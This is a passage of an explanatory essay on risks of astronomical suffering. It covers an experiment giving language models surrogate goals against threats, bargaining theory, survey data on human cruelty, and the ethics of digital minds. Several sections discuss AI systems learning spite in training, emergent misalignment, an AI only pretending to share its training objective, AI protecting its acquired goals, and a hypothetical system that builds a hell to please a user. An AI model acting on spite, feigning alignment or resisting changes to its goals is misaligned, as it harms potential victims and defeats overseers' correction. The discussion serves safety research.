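In a 2026 experiment, Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They used 101 scenarios, which GPT-4 wrote and people checked and corrected. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money baking pineapple pizzas.

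In early trials, some models never gave in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore silly threats and give in to sufficiently serious ones. The experiment shows how well a model can carry its responses over from one kind of threat to another, but it provides little evidence of how models respond to threats without such instructions.

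The team compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples in which it responded to threats of burning money as it would to real threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** one request asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second asked the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response to the rewritten version.
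- **Scaffolding with fine-tuned translation:** this used the same three steps, but with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

Each of the three steps took place in a separate conversation, so the model that made the decision wasn't told that the original threat was harmless and couldn't use that as a reason to refuse.

The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in. They compared p₀, its chance of giving in to the real threat before the change, with p₁, its chance of giving in to the surrogate threat afterwards. Their error measure is the average of (p₁ − p₀)² across scenarios, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent in every scenario would give an error of 0.01.

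Small samples make this error look too large. If a model gave in to both threats exactly half the time, two sets of 20 responses would still have an average squared difference of 0.025 by chance. The researchers subtracted an estimate of this noise, so their results can fall slightly below zero. A true error of 0.001 would correspond to a typical change of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, and the three-step method was almost as close. Simple prompting did much worse with every model tested. Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to real threats almost unchanged, while simple prompting changed them considerably. GPT-3.5 often refused to do the rewriting, so the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

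The researchers then tested for side effects in 1,216 scenarios where the model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. An agent that campaigned against an art installation because it burned banknotes, for example, would be taking its surrogate goal too far. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. The change was a little over 5 points with a simple prompt, about 9 points with fine-tuning, and more than 10 points with the simple prompt when the models were not allowed to reason first.

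Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on these tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. It did not hurt GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often to say whether it agreed with statements about goals and personality. The researchers favoured the three-step method because it came close to the best match and had the fewest side effects.

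These models were old when the paper appeared in April 2026. The team had fine-tuned GPT-3.5 two years earlier, and the other models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were about as old. Newer models might follow a simple prompt more reliably, but might also be better at noticing when a rewritten threat was originally harmless.

The experiment also tested only the target's side. No other agent chose what to threaten, so it doesn't show that a threatener would pick the harmless target. The target could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, a business might answer negative advertisements with positive ones, but there may be no equivalent response to burnt money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract from an agent with and without a surrogate goal.

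### Whether threateners would switch

A threatener will switch to the surrogate only if it believes the agent really cares about it. Once Alice had her new goal, she would have a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who learnt about it could use it against her. Baumann therefore suggests that she announce the change before making it. Developers could also build the surrogate into an AI system from the start, and threateners might be able to verify this by accurately simulating the system. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on commitments others can verify afterwards, which may be easier than inspecting an agent's goals in advance.

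If Bob thinks the surrogate is a bluff, he will threaten Alice's life, as he would have anyway. She still cares about her life and responds as before, so the failed surrogate leaves her no worse off. The same is true if Bob has never heard of the surrogate. In the example with the altruist, if nine in ten threateners switched to burning resources and the rest continued as before, the expected harm from executed threats would fall from 50 to 5.

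A threatener that finds both threats equally attractive might still choose the real one. To prevent this, the altruist could make the agent less willing to give in to real threats. If the agent gave in to them only 30 per cent of the time, a threatener could expect 2.3 from a real threat and 4.5 from a harmless one, and would have a strong reason to choose the harmless one. But if a threatener didn't know about the policy, the expected harm from its threat would rise from 50 to 70.

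A safer option is to make the surrogate slightly more attractive to threateners. The agent might respond to a threat to burn 1 unit as it would to a real threat that would take the threatener 1.2 units to carry out. DiGiovanni suggests in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that this could compensate threateners for the risk that the agent is less responsive to the surrogate than it appears.

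It is hard to know how much compensation threateners would need. In *Surrogate goals and private information*, Baumann (2019) considers threateners who know more than the target about how much each kind of threat would reduce their own payoff, for example because of how third parties would react. Suppose burning resources reduces every threatener's payoff by 1, while causing suffering reduces it by 0.5 for some and 1.5 for others. Those who would lose only 0.5 by causing suffering will keep making real threats.

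The altruist could win them over by making the agent respond just as strongly when a threatener burns only 0.4. But the other threateners could then burn only 0.4 too. With a demand worth 10, they would break even if the agent gave in only 4 per cent of the time, instead of 13 per cent.

Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several people care about the same thing. In Baumann's example, Alice's relatives don't want her to die either. If each of them adopts a different surrogate, Bob may prefer to threaten Alice's life, because that puts pressure on the whole family at once. Altruists who care about the same digital minds would have the same problem. They could adopt matching surrogates, but each might be tempted to choose a rarer one that attracted fewer threats.

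Spiteful threateners, who want the target to suffer, are harder still to redirect. Suppose a threatener gains 10 from a concession and loses 1 by carrying out either threat, but also gets satisfaction worth 3 from carrying out the real one. If the agent gives in half the time, the real threat is worth 6 on average and the harmless one only 4.5. To make them equally attractive, the agent would have to give in to harmless threats about 64 per cent of the time, which would hand more resources to a cruel agent. Redirection doesn't help against a cruel agent that wants no concession, because that agent has no reason to make a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk studies spite and sadism in AI systems under a separate research agenda.

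### Whether the method would invite more threats

Threatening to do something harmless may carry a lower risk of punishment than threatening to do harm. Baumann points out that death threats are illegal, whereas making a platinum sphere is not. If extortionists could be equally effective by threatening to burn their own money, they might make more threats. Fewer beings would suffer from executed threats, but altruists might lose more of their resources.

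Knowing that conflict will be harmless could also make bargainers more aggressive, much as insurance can make people less careful. In an agenda that the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni gives this as a main reason why agents might reject a safe Pareto improvement. Agents will hesitate to take part if doing so leads others to demand more of them.

One proposed safeguard is that an agent should make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part, but this may not be enough. Suppose an AI system expects most others to take part, so it demands 60 per cent of some resource from everyone. It would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known that a particular rival wouldn't take part. If that rival demands 50 per cent, the two demands add up to more than the whole, and a dispute they could have settled becomes a real conflict. A stricter safeguard would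 require the AI to demand what it would have demanded if it had known the rival wouldn't take part. DiGiovanni says researchers have not settled whether this is necessary.

Timing would matter under the stricter rule. An agent that already has the surrogate goal will set its demands carefully, because it dislikes the threats that might follow. An owner who sets the demands first and plans to add the surrogate goal later has less reason for restraint, because they expect the threats to be harmless. Developers might therefore need to install surrogate goals before their systems make any other bargaining commitments.

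### How the opportunity could be lost

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely. Even when everyone would benefit from some improvement, the parties may insist on different ones. The program-game result only partly solves this problem. DiGiovanni acknowledges, for example, that agents might set their demands using crude information, such as whether a rival uses these methods at all, and bargain harder against those that do. The published algorithm also offers its fallback outcome too freely, which others could exploit, although this looks fixable.

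Some improvements would still leave a dangerous conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a powerful successor AI. A demands a 50 per cent share for its values, while B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Renegotiation programs could replace the doomsday device with a contest in which both try to seize control without using such weapons. This is better for both, but they are still fighting for power, and the winner may be willing to use threats again.

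People or early AI systems could also rule out these methods by accident. Suppose developers forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, even to prevent something worse. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult anyone, and thinks it would add little risk. Developers would still need to be confident that the AI could not use the exception to justify other changes to its values.

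The agenda includes plans to test whether current models recommend hasty commitments that would prevent safe Pareto improvements later, and to persuade AI companies to keep such improvements possible where this takes little effort. DiGiovanni reports that the models available in April 2026 were mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas, even when given a lot of background material. It is unclear whether general progress in AI will fix this, since these bargaining methods are new and models have few examples to learn from.

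## Cruelty wanted for its own sake

Surrogate goals can't redirect an agent that wants suffering for its own sake. The third premise of the argument covers such agents as well as agents that make threats.

### Spite, sadism and retribution

Spite means valuing harm to others for its own sake. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes it as an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. An agent may be spiteful towards everyone, towards one group, or only towards those it thinks have wronged it.

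A sadist enjoys causing or watching suffering and so needs a victim who can feel, whereas a spiteful collector might be satisfied with burning a rival's paintings. *What is malevolence?*, an essay on cruel and callous personality traits, cites experiments suggesting that sadistic people care whether the victim is really suffering, not just whether they look hurt. If future sadists are similar, they would find a lifelike puppet a poor substitute for a digital mind that can suffer.

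Retributivists believe that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer. They would want a thief to suffer even if nobody else ever heard about it, whereas a judge who imprisons thieves only to discourage theft would gladly switch to a kinder method that worked as well.

These motives could lead to very different amounts of suffering. A sadist might be content with a few victims to watch, and nobody knows whether powerful sadists would create suffering they could never observe. Someone who thinks that a tenth of humanity deserves torment has a reason to want all of those people punished, even if no one watches. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026) argues that cruel individuals mostly have self-centred desires, so others could perhaps buy them off, while fanatics are more likely to want harm on principle and on a large scale.

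Cruelty can also begin as a bargaining tactic. An agent might make itself want others to suffer so that altruists would offer it concessions to refrain from harming anyone. The desire would then be real, so the agent would still have a reason to cause suffering even if altruists had a policy of refusing concessions.

### What torturers want

The 1984 United Nations Convention against Torture defines torture as severe pain or suffering that officials intentionally inflict, or allow others to inflict, for purposes such as getting a confession, punishing someone or intimidating people. Some of these purposes are strategic, and others can be ends in themselves.

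| Use of torture | What the torturer wants | What would remove the reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Confession or information | The victim's words | Another way to get them |
| Intimidation | Obedience from the victim or from those who hear about it | Obedience, or the lack of an audience |
| Punishment as a deterrent | Fewer offences | A milder penalty that deters as well |
| Punishment as desert | The offender's pain | Coming to believe that the victim doesn't deserve it |
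| Pleasure | The victim's pain | Losing the taste for it |

During the Great Purge of the 1930s, Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented acts of treason. This torture was strategic, because the confessions were useful to the regime. Some other dictators' behavior is harder to explain as strategy. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) cites biographers who say that Mao enjoyed watching torture and imitating the victims. It also quotes Albert Speer, who said that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the men who had plotted to kill him being hanged. If Speer was right, watching the film again and again didn't extract information or frighten anyone.

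Motives are harder to separate in a whole system of torture. The Nazi concentration camps, the Soviet Gulag and the Khmer Rouge prison at Tuol Sleng all used torture systematically. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* accepts that deterrence, information and social control were important reasons, but infers that retribution also played a part, because the suffering often seemed to exceed what those purposes required. This inference is plausible but uncertain, because officials who lose nothing by causing extra pain have little reason to stop at the useful amount, even if they don't value the pain itself.

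States have increasingly outlawed torture, whatever its purpose. Courts once sentenced people to death by burning, by hanging, drawing and quartering, or, in China, by lingchi (slow cutting). Most European states abolished judicial torture in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and China abolished lingchi in 1905. More than 170 states have joined the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, even in war.

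This is good evidence that societies can come to reject cruelty they once staged in public. But torture continues, partly because no outside authority can reliably enforce the ban. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes torture as standard practice in North Korea's political prison camps and reports that the Taliban have tortured former officials since returning to power in 2021. North Korea's economy is tiny, but other states hesitate to intervene because the regime could do them enormous damage.

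### How many people want others to suffer

Psychologists have surveyed many people about cruelty. The largest public dataset on the "Dark Factor", a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at others' expense, covers more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. A long-running German household survey includes questions about revenge. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries about eternal punishment, and analyses the answers of the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency.

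| Attitude | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Would like to make some people suffer, even at the price of going to hell with them | Dark Factor dataset | 17% |
| Would take a punch if someone they disliked would get two | Dark Factor dataset | 21% |
| Take revenge after a serious wrong | German household survey, 2021 | About 12% |
| Want humans to create a hell if none exists (strict measure) | United States, Britain, Pakistan | 11–14% |
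| The same | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | 19–25% |

The strict measure counts only people who agreed that humans should create hell if it doesn't exist, chose "forever" when asked how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. The result depends heavily on these conditions. In the Pakistani sample, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, 25 per cent also chose "forever", and about 11 per cent met all three conditions.

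Such answers may be a poor guide to what people would do. Some respondents probably read a question about evil people as an invitation to condemn them, and others may have clicked quickly to earn more per hour. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani respondents passed the checks, so that country's figure is especially doubtful. Online samples also don't represent whole populations. But people have a reason to hide cruel wishes, and powerful AI might make acting on a wish almost as easy as ticking a box in a survey.

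People can believe in hell without wanting to build one. Christianity and Islam reserve final judgement for God, so most believers would consider a man-made hell blasphemous, and many Christians believe that God will eventually save everyone. The danger would come from people who misread their tradition, perhaps because they wanted to make its prophecies come true. Many respondents in Britain and China were atheists or agnostics, so the attitude isn't only religious.

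Some evidence about behaviour comes from experimental games in which players can give up part of their own earnings to reduce someone else's. Macé and colleagues cite a 2019 review of research on revenge, which found that people punish others in these games even when they know they will never meet again, so they can't be doing it to protect themselves from the same person. When deciding how severe a punishment should be, people also pay more attention to the seriousness of the offence than to whether the punishment would prevent another.

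These results suggest that many people want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake, even if that desire evolved because it deterred attacks. But players in such games lose small sums, and researchers dispute how well the findings apply outside the laboratory. Macé and colleagues think people rarely want to inflict great harm on others unconditionally. Nearly everyone wants to punish some kinds of wrongdoing, but most people do not want to torment anyone endlessly or punish large parts of humanity.

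### Cruel people in power

Most people who want someone to suffer have little power to make it happen. Althaus and Baumann argue that people with the most dangerous personalities are more likely than others to gain power. They call a person malevolent if he or she clearly has a very high level of at least one of four traits: narcissism, psychopathy, sadism and Machiavellianism, which means manipulating others for one's own ends. Many narcissistic and Machiavellian people crave power. Where the rule of law has broken down, people reluctant to betray or murder rivals are also at a disadvantage.

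Some data support this. *What is malevolence?* reports that candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point measure of the Dark Factor. It also cites a review of 16 samples, totalling 11,497 adults, that estimated the rate of psychopathy at 4.5 per cent in the general population and 12.9 per cent in samples from certain professions, including managers and executives. The estimate for the general population falls to 1.2 per cent with a stricter checklist that gives more weight to criminal behaviour.

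This is better evidence that callous people seek power than that cruel people do, because a psychopath may be indifferent to suffering without wanting it. Politicians also differ from students in many other ways, including age. Sadists do seem to seek status and dominance, but that may be because many of them are also narcissistic or psychopathic. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison rather than in government.

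Death has so far limited how long cruel rulers can stay in power. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died, and their successors were less brutal. Althaus and Baumann worry that a future dictator could escape this limit by running a copy of their mind on a computer. AI could also take over surveillance and policing, so the ruler would no longer depend on people who might rebel. Nobody could restrain such a ruler if they controlled the whole world.

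A cruel regime could last without conquering everyone. If defence remains easier than attack, it might hold a small part of settled space indefinitely, much as North Korea has survived beside far richer neighbours. Other powers might also be reluctant to fight for victims they had never met, especially if they doubted that digital minds could suffer.

Critics can object that ideologies and institutions matter more than personalities. Althaus and Baumann largely agree about the past, and say that fascism, violent communism and religious fundamentalism have plausibly had a much bigger impact. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists fanatical ideologies as a major cause of eight of the ten worst mass killings since 1800, though it describes several of its classifications as debatable. Althaus and Baumann reply that leaders still make a difference, since Stalin did far more harm than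 Khrushchev or Gorbachev, who shared much the same ideology. The comparison is imperfect because the three men ruled at different times and Stalin had crushed much of the opposition before the others took over.

Power may also make people cruel. Keeping malevolent candidates out of office would then achieve less, but rulers who could never be removed would be even more dangerous. Historians may also notice signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm and miss them in others, which would make the link between personality and atrocity look stronger than it is.

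Greed can cause suffering on a huge scale. One reader, commenting on *What is malevolence?*, argued that colonial powers kept their colonies for as long as it was profitable, and that malevolence had little to do with it. But people who exploit others for profit have no reason to continue once a machine can do the work more cheaply, while people who want their victims to suffer still have a reason to go on.

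### How war strengthens hatred

Conflict can create cruel motives as well as give cruel people an opportunity. Baumann's *Risk factors for s-risks* (Center on Long-Term Risk) names four conditions that would make s-risks more likely: very advanced technology, little effort to prevent suffering, inadequate security, and polarisation between groups with different values. Baumann guesses that a world with all four would be more than four times as bad as a world with one, because a society that works well in other respects can partly make up for a single weakness. For example, a government that reached fair compromises might protect potential victims even if few people cared about preventing suffering.

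A war can remove several of these protections at once. It makes compromise look like betrayal and weakens the authorities who might stop people from taking revenge. It also gives each side real injuries to avenge, and carrying out threats would do the same. A threatener that began with no ill will could therefore end up with enemies who want it to suffer, and might come to hate them in return.

Some historical cases support this. Russia's collapse in the First World War preceded the October Revolution, and the Nazis rose amid the political and economic turmoil that followed Germany's defeat. Revolutions also seem to favour ambitious and ruthless leaders. Once in power, such leaders may divide their societies further, which helps others like them gain power.

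Societies with strong safeguards can also lose their restraint. Anti-communist forces in Indonesia killed between 500,000 and 1 million people in 1965 and 1966, with encouragement from American intelligence officials. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, critics argued that the killings show that confident mainstream ideologies can be dangerous, not only extreme ones. An author replied that fanatical anti-communism had led a democracy to violate its own principles. On either view, hostility towards an enemy made mass killing acceptable to people who would normally have condemned it.

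Hatred doesn't always outlast a war. France and West Germany became close partners within two decades of 1945, and the Second World War led to the founding of the United Nations. Much probably depends on whether the winners can build institutions that protect both sides. Such institutions would be harder to build after a war that ended in a permanent stalemate or with one side at the other's mercy.

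### Why spite leaves fewer possible agreements

Spite also makes it harder to settle disputes that began over something else. Macé and colleagues point out that a spiteful agent is less averse to a destructive conflict, because it values the other side's losses, and finds victory more rewarding, because the other side ends up with less.

Take the earlier example of two states dividing a prize worth 100. A expects 70 from war and B expects 10, so any peaceful share for A between 70 and 90 suits both. Now suppose that A counts each unit that B receives as a loss of s to itself. A values a share x at x − s(100 − x), and war at 70 − 10s. It will therefore accept a peaceful share only if

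x ≥ (70 + 90s) / (1 + s).

If s is 0.5, roughly the degree of spite that would lead someone to take one punch so that an enemy would get two, A demands at least 76.7 instead of 70. If s is 1, A demands at least 80. B will still concede up to 90, so a deal remains possible however spiteful A becomes, but fewer deals are acceptable to both.

When both sides are spiteful, there may be no division that both would accept instead of fighting. If B also has a weight of 0.5, it will concede at most 83.3, so an acceptable division gives A between 76.7 and 83.3. If both weights are 1, the only acceptable division gives A exactly 80. In general, the two sides can agree on a division in this model only if the product of their weights is at most 1.

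Even mild spite can cause a war if the other side doesn't know about it. Suppose B offers A 72 because it thinks A cares only about its own share. A would accept if that were true, but would fight if it had a spite weight of 0.5. B could avoid this by offering more, but would then give A more than necessary whenever A wasn't spiteful.

Spite may make promises less believable too. People whom a fanatic considers evil have good reason to believe the fanatic's threats to kill them and to doubt any promise to help them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of Nazi Germany, which signed a non-aggression pact with the Soviet Union in 1939 and invaded it two years later. A target that gives in to such an agent may suffer anyway, which weakens the case for any settlement.

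### How training could make an AI spiteful

Spite that others know about can also be an advantage. In the example above, B has to offer a spiteful A at least 76.7, although an ordinary A would have settled for 70. Macé and colleagues suggest that AI training could favour spite because it commits an agent to fighting even when fighting looks irrational, so others give way. This works only if they can tell that the agent is spiteful.

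Training could also reward harm directly. Suppose one agent has 10 points, its rival has 12, and developers keep only the higher scorer. If the agent gives up half a point to destroy 3 of its rival's points, it wins 9.5 to 9. If developers judged each agent only by its own score, the agent would lose half a point and gain nothing. An agent trained on many contests of the first kind might come to value its rivals' losses for their own sake.

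An AI might instead learn spite by copying people. People sometimes take revenge that doesn't benefit them, and an AI trained to imitate that behaviour could also pick up the motive.

Finally, a habit that is useful in training might become harmful in new situations. Agents in a training game could learn to punish any betrayal forever. If this threat deterred all betrayal, no agent would have to carry it out, so training would never correct its severity. The agents might then punish far too harshly the first time someone betrayed them after training.

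Developers could address these causes by judging agents on their own results instead of their rank, replacing zero-sum contests, filtering vengeful examples out of the training data, and searching for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalise it. These changes might take little effort. But an AI may sometimes need to punish others to deter them, so developers need tests that distinguish this from a wish to cause harm. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* left such tests to future work.

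Removing spite could also backfire. If rivals knew that an AI with good values was no longer spiteful, they might offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already made binding commitments. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

They mainly hope to limit the damage if developers fail to give an AI the goals they intended. An AI will tend to protect whatever goals it ends up with, so one that starts without spite might stay that way. However, developers would have to keep spite out of an AI whose other motives they had failed to control. Careful early training could do this if the motives formed then tend to become lasting goals. If early motives leave no trace, developers would have to rely on a training objective that never rewards harm, which could also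 fail if the AI only pretended to share that objective.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's earlier experiments concentrated on suffering that results from conflict. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* also covers AI systems that want to cause suffering outside any conflict, and puts more emphasis on spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. Its subject is "personas", groups of traits that tend to go together in the text a language model learns from. If training strengthens one trait in a group, the others may appear too, even in situations the training never covered.

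Experiments have shown that training a model on a narrow task can make it behave maliciously in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known example, from 2025, models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. The agenda mentions similar changes in models trained on unpopular aesthetic preferences and in models that learned to exploit flaws in their tasks to get high scores. Cruel traits also tend to occur together in people, so a model that learns about people from their writing might connect those traits too.

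Researchers have found some ways to weaken these effects. According to PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil*, a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program found that models can unexpectedly develop an "evil" trait, and suggested that deliberately inducing it during training could make a model less evil later. The idea is that if researchers switch the trait on artificially, training no longer has to change the model in that direction, and they can switch the trait off afterwards. *A Case for Model Persona Research* (Warncke, Riché and Tan, 2025) lists a related method, inoculation prompting, among the Center's past work. Researchers tell a model to show the unwanted trait during training, so that it is less likely to do so later when nobody asks.

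These results make it more plausible that training could accidentally produce a malicious AI, and that developers could prevent this. They are weaker evidence about spite as a lasting goal. A model loses nothing by giving a cruel answer, so doing so doesn't show that it would give up resources to make someone suffer. It may only be imitating a villain from fiction.

An AI with no spite could still carry out the wishes of a cruel owner. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that the worst futures may come from AI systems that faithfully do what fanatics want. It describes a hypothetical system that builds a hell without being told to, to please a user who expects one to exist. To prevent this, developers would have to make AI systems that refuse to act on cruel wishes, or keep the most powerful systems away from people who have them.

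## How much suffering a given share of resources could produce, and how it weighs

The fourth premise of the argument is that technology will make it possible to produce suffering on a large scale with few resources, and the fifth is that this suffering could weigh heavily against the good in the future. If both are true, cruel agents and threateners could do enormous harm even if they only ever controlled a small share of the future's resources. How much this harm would matter depends on how much suffering that share could produce, compared with the happiness other agents could produce with theirs, and on how much each counts morally.

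### Minds built to suffer

Human brains spend much of their energy on tasks that have little to do with feeling good or bad, such as seeing and keeping the body upright. A digital mind built for work would presumably use most of its computation for that work. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, considers computers designed to produce as much pleasure ("hedonium") or pain ("dolorium") as possible per unit of energy. If pleasure and pain are all that counts, Shulman expects both to matter far more than computers optimised for other tasks, probably by several orders of magnitude.

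Suppose that minds built for work produce 1 unit of happiness per joule, and that dolorium produces 1,000 units of suffering per joule. A civilisation that spent 99 per cent of its energy on workers and 1 per cent on dolorium would produce about ten times as much suffering as happiness. The figure of 1,000 is invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real one. But if dolorium is anywhere near that efficient, the share of resources a cruel agent controls is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

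All this assumes that digital minds can feel, which philosophers still dispute. It also assumes that someone could work out which computations produce suffering, and that running the same painful experience a million times is a million times as bad as running it once. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) notes that digital minds might contribute extremely good or bad lives because they would be easy to copy and could have kinds of experience that animals can't. But he concentrates on animals, since digital minds could be so alien that it is "easy to get lost in conceptual fog".

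Many philosophers think a being matters morally only if it can have good or bad feelings. Others think consciousness is enough, even without such feelings, and some think preferences are enough, even without consciousness. On the last view, someone could wrong a machine that felt nothing by frustrating its preferences, although the machine would not suffer.

If digital minds cannot feel, hedonium and dolorium are both impossible. Someone who values knowledge or beauty for their own sake might still find some good in a galaxy full of unfeeling machines, and would have less suffering to weigh against that good.

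### Whether suffering is cheaper to make than happiness

If the same energy could produce k times as much suffering as happiness, a cruel agent would need only 1/k of a benevolent agent's resources to produce as much suffering as the other produces happiness. Shulman's starting guess is that k equals 1. Pain and pleasure may both depend on memory, on links to decision-making and on a mind's ability to reflect on what it feels, and there is no obvious reason these would take more computing for one than for the other.

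Animals are a poor guide to how strong pleasure could be compared with pain, because evolution favored making their worst pains stronger than their best pleasures. Suppose an animal can expect ten more chances to have offspring. It would lose all ten if it died from an injury, while a successful mating uses only one. It therefore needs a stronger deterrent against fatal injury than incentive to mate. The designers of hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, would not need to preserve this imbalance and would make pleasure as strong as they could.

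Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, is not wholly convinced by the objection that some animals win very large prizes, such as a dominant male's chance to father dozens of offspring. Fathering dozens of offspring takes many separate acts, he argues, whereas a single injury can end them all. Tomasik (2015), in *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, likewise accepts that severe pains in evolved animals tend to be more intense than severe pleasures, but also that the underlying algorithms look fairly symmetric in principle.

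A commenter on Shulman's post gave a different reason to expect pain to take fewer resources to produce than pleasure. Far more arrangements of a body's parts are deadly than healthy, and stimulating nerves can easily cause horrific pain but not great pleasure. If good states are rarer and more fragile than bad ones, they should take more effort to create and maintain. Shulman replied that evolution attached pain to damage because damage is worth avoiding, and linked pain directly to certain nerves because damage is easy to detect in one place. A designer would not have to copy either arrangement.

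The reply works for feelings that a designer can switch on directly. It works less well if a good life requires the world to be a certain way. Suppose a mind has accurate information about its children and is satisfied only when they are safe. Its designer would have to keep the children safe, and could not satisfy the mind just by adjusting its circuits.

Knutsson (2017) questions whether the comparison makes sense. If someone asked whether a joule could produce more units of fear or more units of pride, we would naturally ask what a unit of fear is. One proposal is to count the smallest differences in pleasure or pain that a subject can notice. But a machine built to produce as many of these as possible might not seem to suffer severely, even if it scored far higher than a person in agony. Shulman suggests comparing how agents choose between pains and pleasures, or how many neurons each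 involves. These methods could give different answers, and we would still not know whether either one measures what matters morally.

Knutsson adds that dolorium might be easier to invent than hedonium, even if the two ran equally efficiently. This would matter most for an agent with little time or money. Suppose it took 1,000 units of energy to design dolorium and 10,000 to design hedonium, and each then produced 1 unit of feeling per unit of energy. An agent with 11,000 units of energy could produce 10,000 units of suffering but only 1,000 of happiness. With a trillion units of energy, the difference would be negligible.

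Designers might also create suffering without seeking it. Vinding points out that intense suffering seems to have helped animals survive, so it might also help digital minds competing with one another. Some people hope engineers could instead motivate minds with "gradients of bliss", so that a worker who made a mistake would feel slightly less wonderful. *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness* explores why evolution did not do this with animals, but its author remains "very confused". If suffering is a better motivator, competition could produce a great deal of it, although less per joule than dolorium would.

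### Complex value and simple suffering

Many people want more from the future than pleasure. They want friendship, knowledge, freedom and achievement, and would think a future with only one of these had gone badly wrong. But intense suffering alone seems enough to make a future very bad. The philosopher Thomas Hurka compared a world that contained only intense, mindless pleasure with one that contained only intense physical pain. He thought the first might be good, but not very good, while the second would be far worse than nothing.

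This matters for the resource comparison because simple experiences may need much less computing than complex ones. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give people any experience they wanted, and many people say they would not plug in because they want real friends and real achievements. A simulation could meet that demand by including other conscious people, but it would then also have to run their minds and a shared world. Suppose producing a given amount of good this way took 1,000 times as much energy as someone who cared only about pleasure would need to produce the same amount with hedonium. For a person who gave simple pleasure no value, k would then be 1,000 even if hedonium and dolorium were equally efficient.

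Complexity makes good lives require more resources, but it could also make them more valuable. If each complex life were worth 1,000 times as much as the simple pleasure of one hedonium mind, the two effects might cancel out. The comparison depends on value per unit of energy, which the belief that value is complex doesn't determine. People who hold this belief also don't have to consider pleasure worthless. Hurka allowed that a world of mindless pleasure might be good, so a large enough amount of it could still offset some suffering.

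Complexity can make suffering worse too. Dying alone in pain seems worse than feeling the same pain in company, and feeling alone requires some understanding of other people. The asymmetry is that pain can be terrible without such complexity. For someone who cares only about the balance of pleasure and pain, k = 1 is a reasonable guess, but little evidence supports it. People who think a good future needs much more than pleasure should probably use a higher k, perhaps much higher.

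### Symmetric, weighted and lexical views

How much suffering matters depends on how it weighs against happiness, as well as on how efficiently resources could produce it. Let w be the number of units of happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering. On a symmetric view, such as classical utilitarianism, w is 1, and on a weighted view it is larger. Tomasik holds that preventing suffering has a moral urgency that creating happiness lacks, even if some minds could feel pleasures as strong as the strongest pains. The thesis *Asymmetries and Ill-Being* argues that pain is worse than an equally intense pleasure is good.

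On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On purported positive goods outweighing suffering* explains that people who hold such views may still accept that pleasure can outweigh milder suffering. They might think that a good party makes up for a headache, but that no number of parties could make up for a month of torture.

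Other theories give suffering extra weight without setting a ratio. On critical-level utilitarianism, the value a new life adds to the world is its welfare minus some fixed level. If that level is 2, a life at +10 adds 8 and a life at −10 subtracts 12, so the bad life counts one and a half times as much. Mogensen notes that some digital futures a classical utilitarian would welcome could be bad on this theory. A civilisation might run huge numbers of copies of a digital mind, each existing for a few minutes to complete a task. Even if the copies were content, each might have less than 2 units of welfare in its brief life, and so make the world worse.

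Many people also feel that creating a miserable person makes the world worse, whereas creating a happy person is merely neutral. If so, one might expect any future with some miserable lives to be bad, however many happy ones it contained. Mogensen shows that this does not follow. Imagine three populations:

- one person with welfare 5;
- the same person, plus two others with welfare 1 each;
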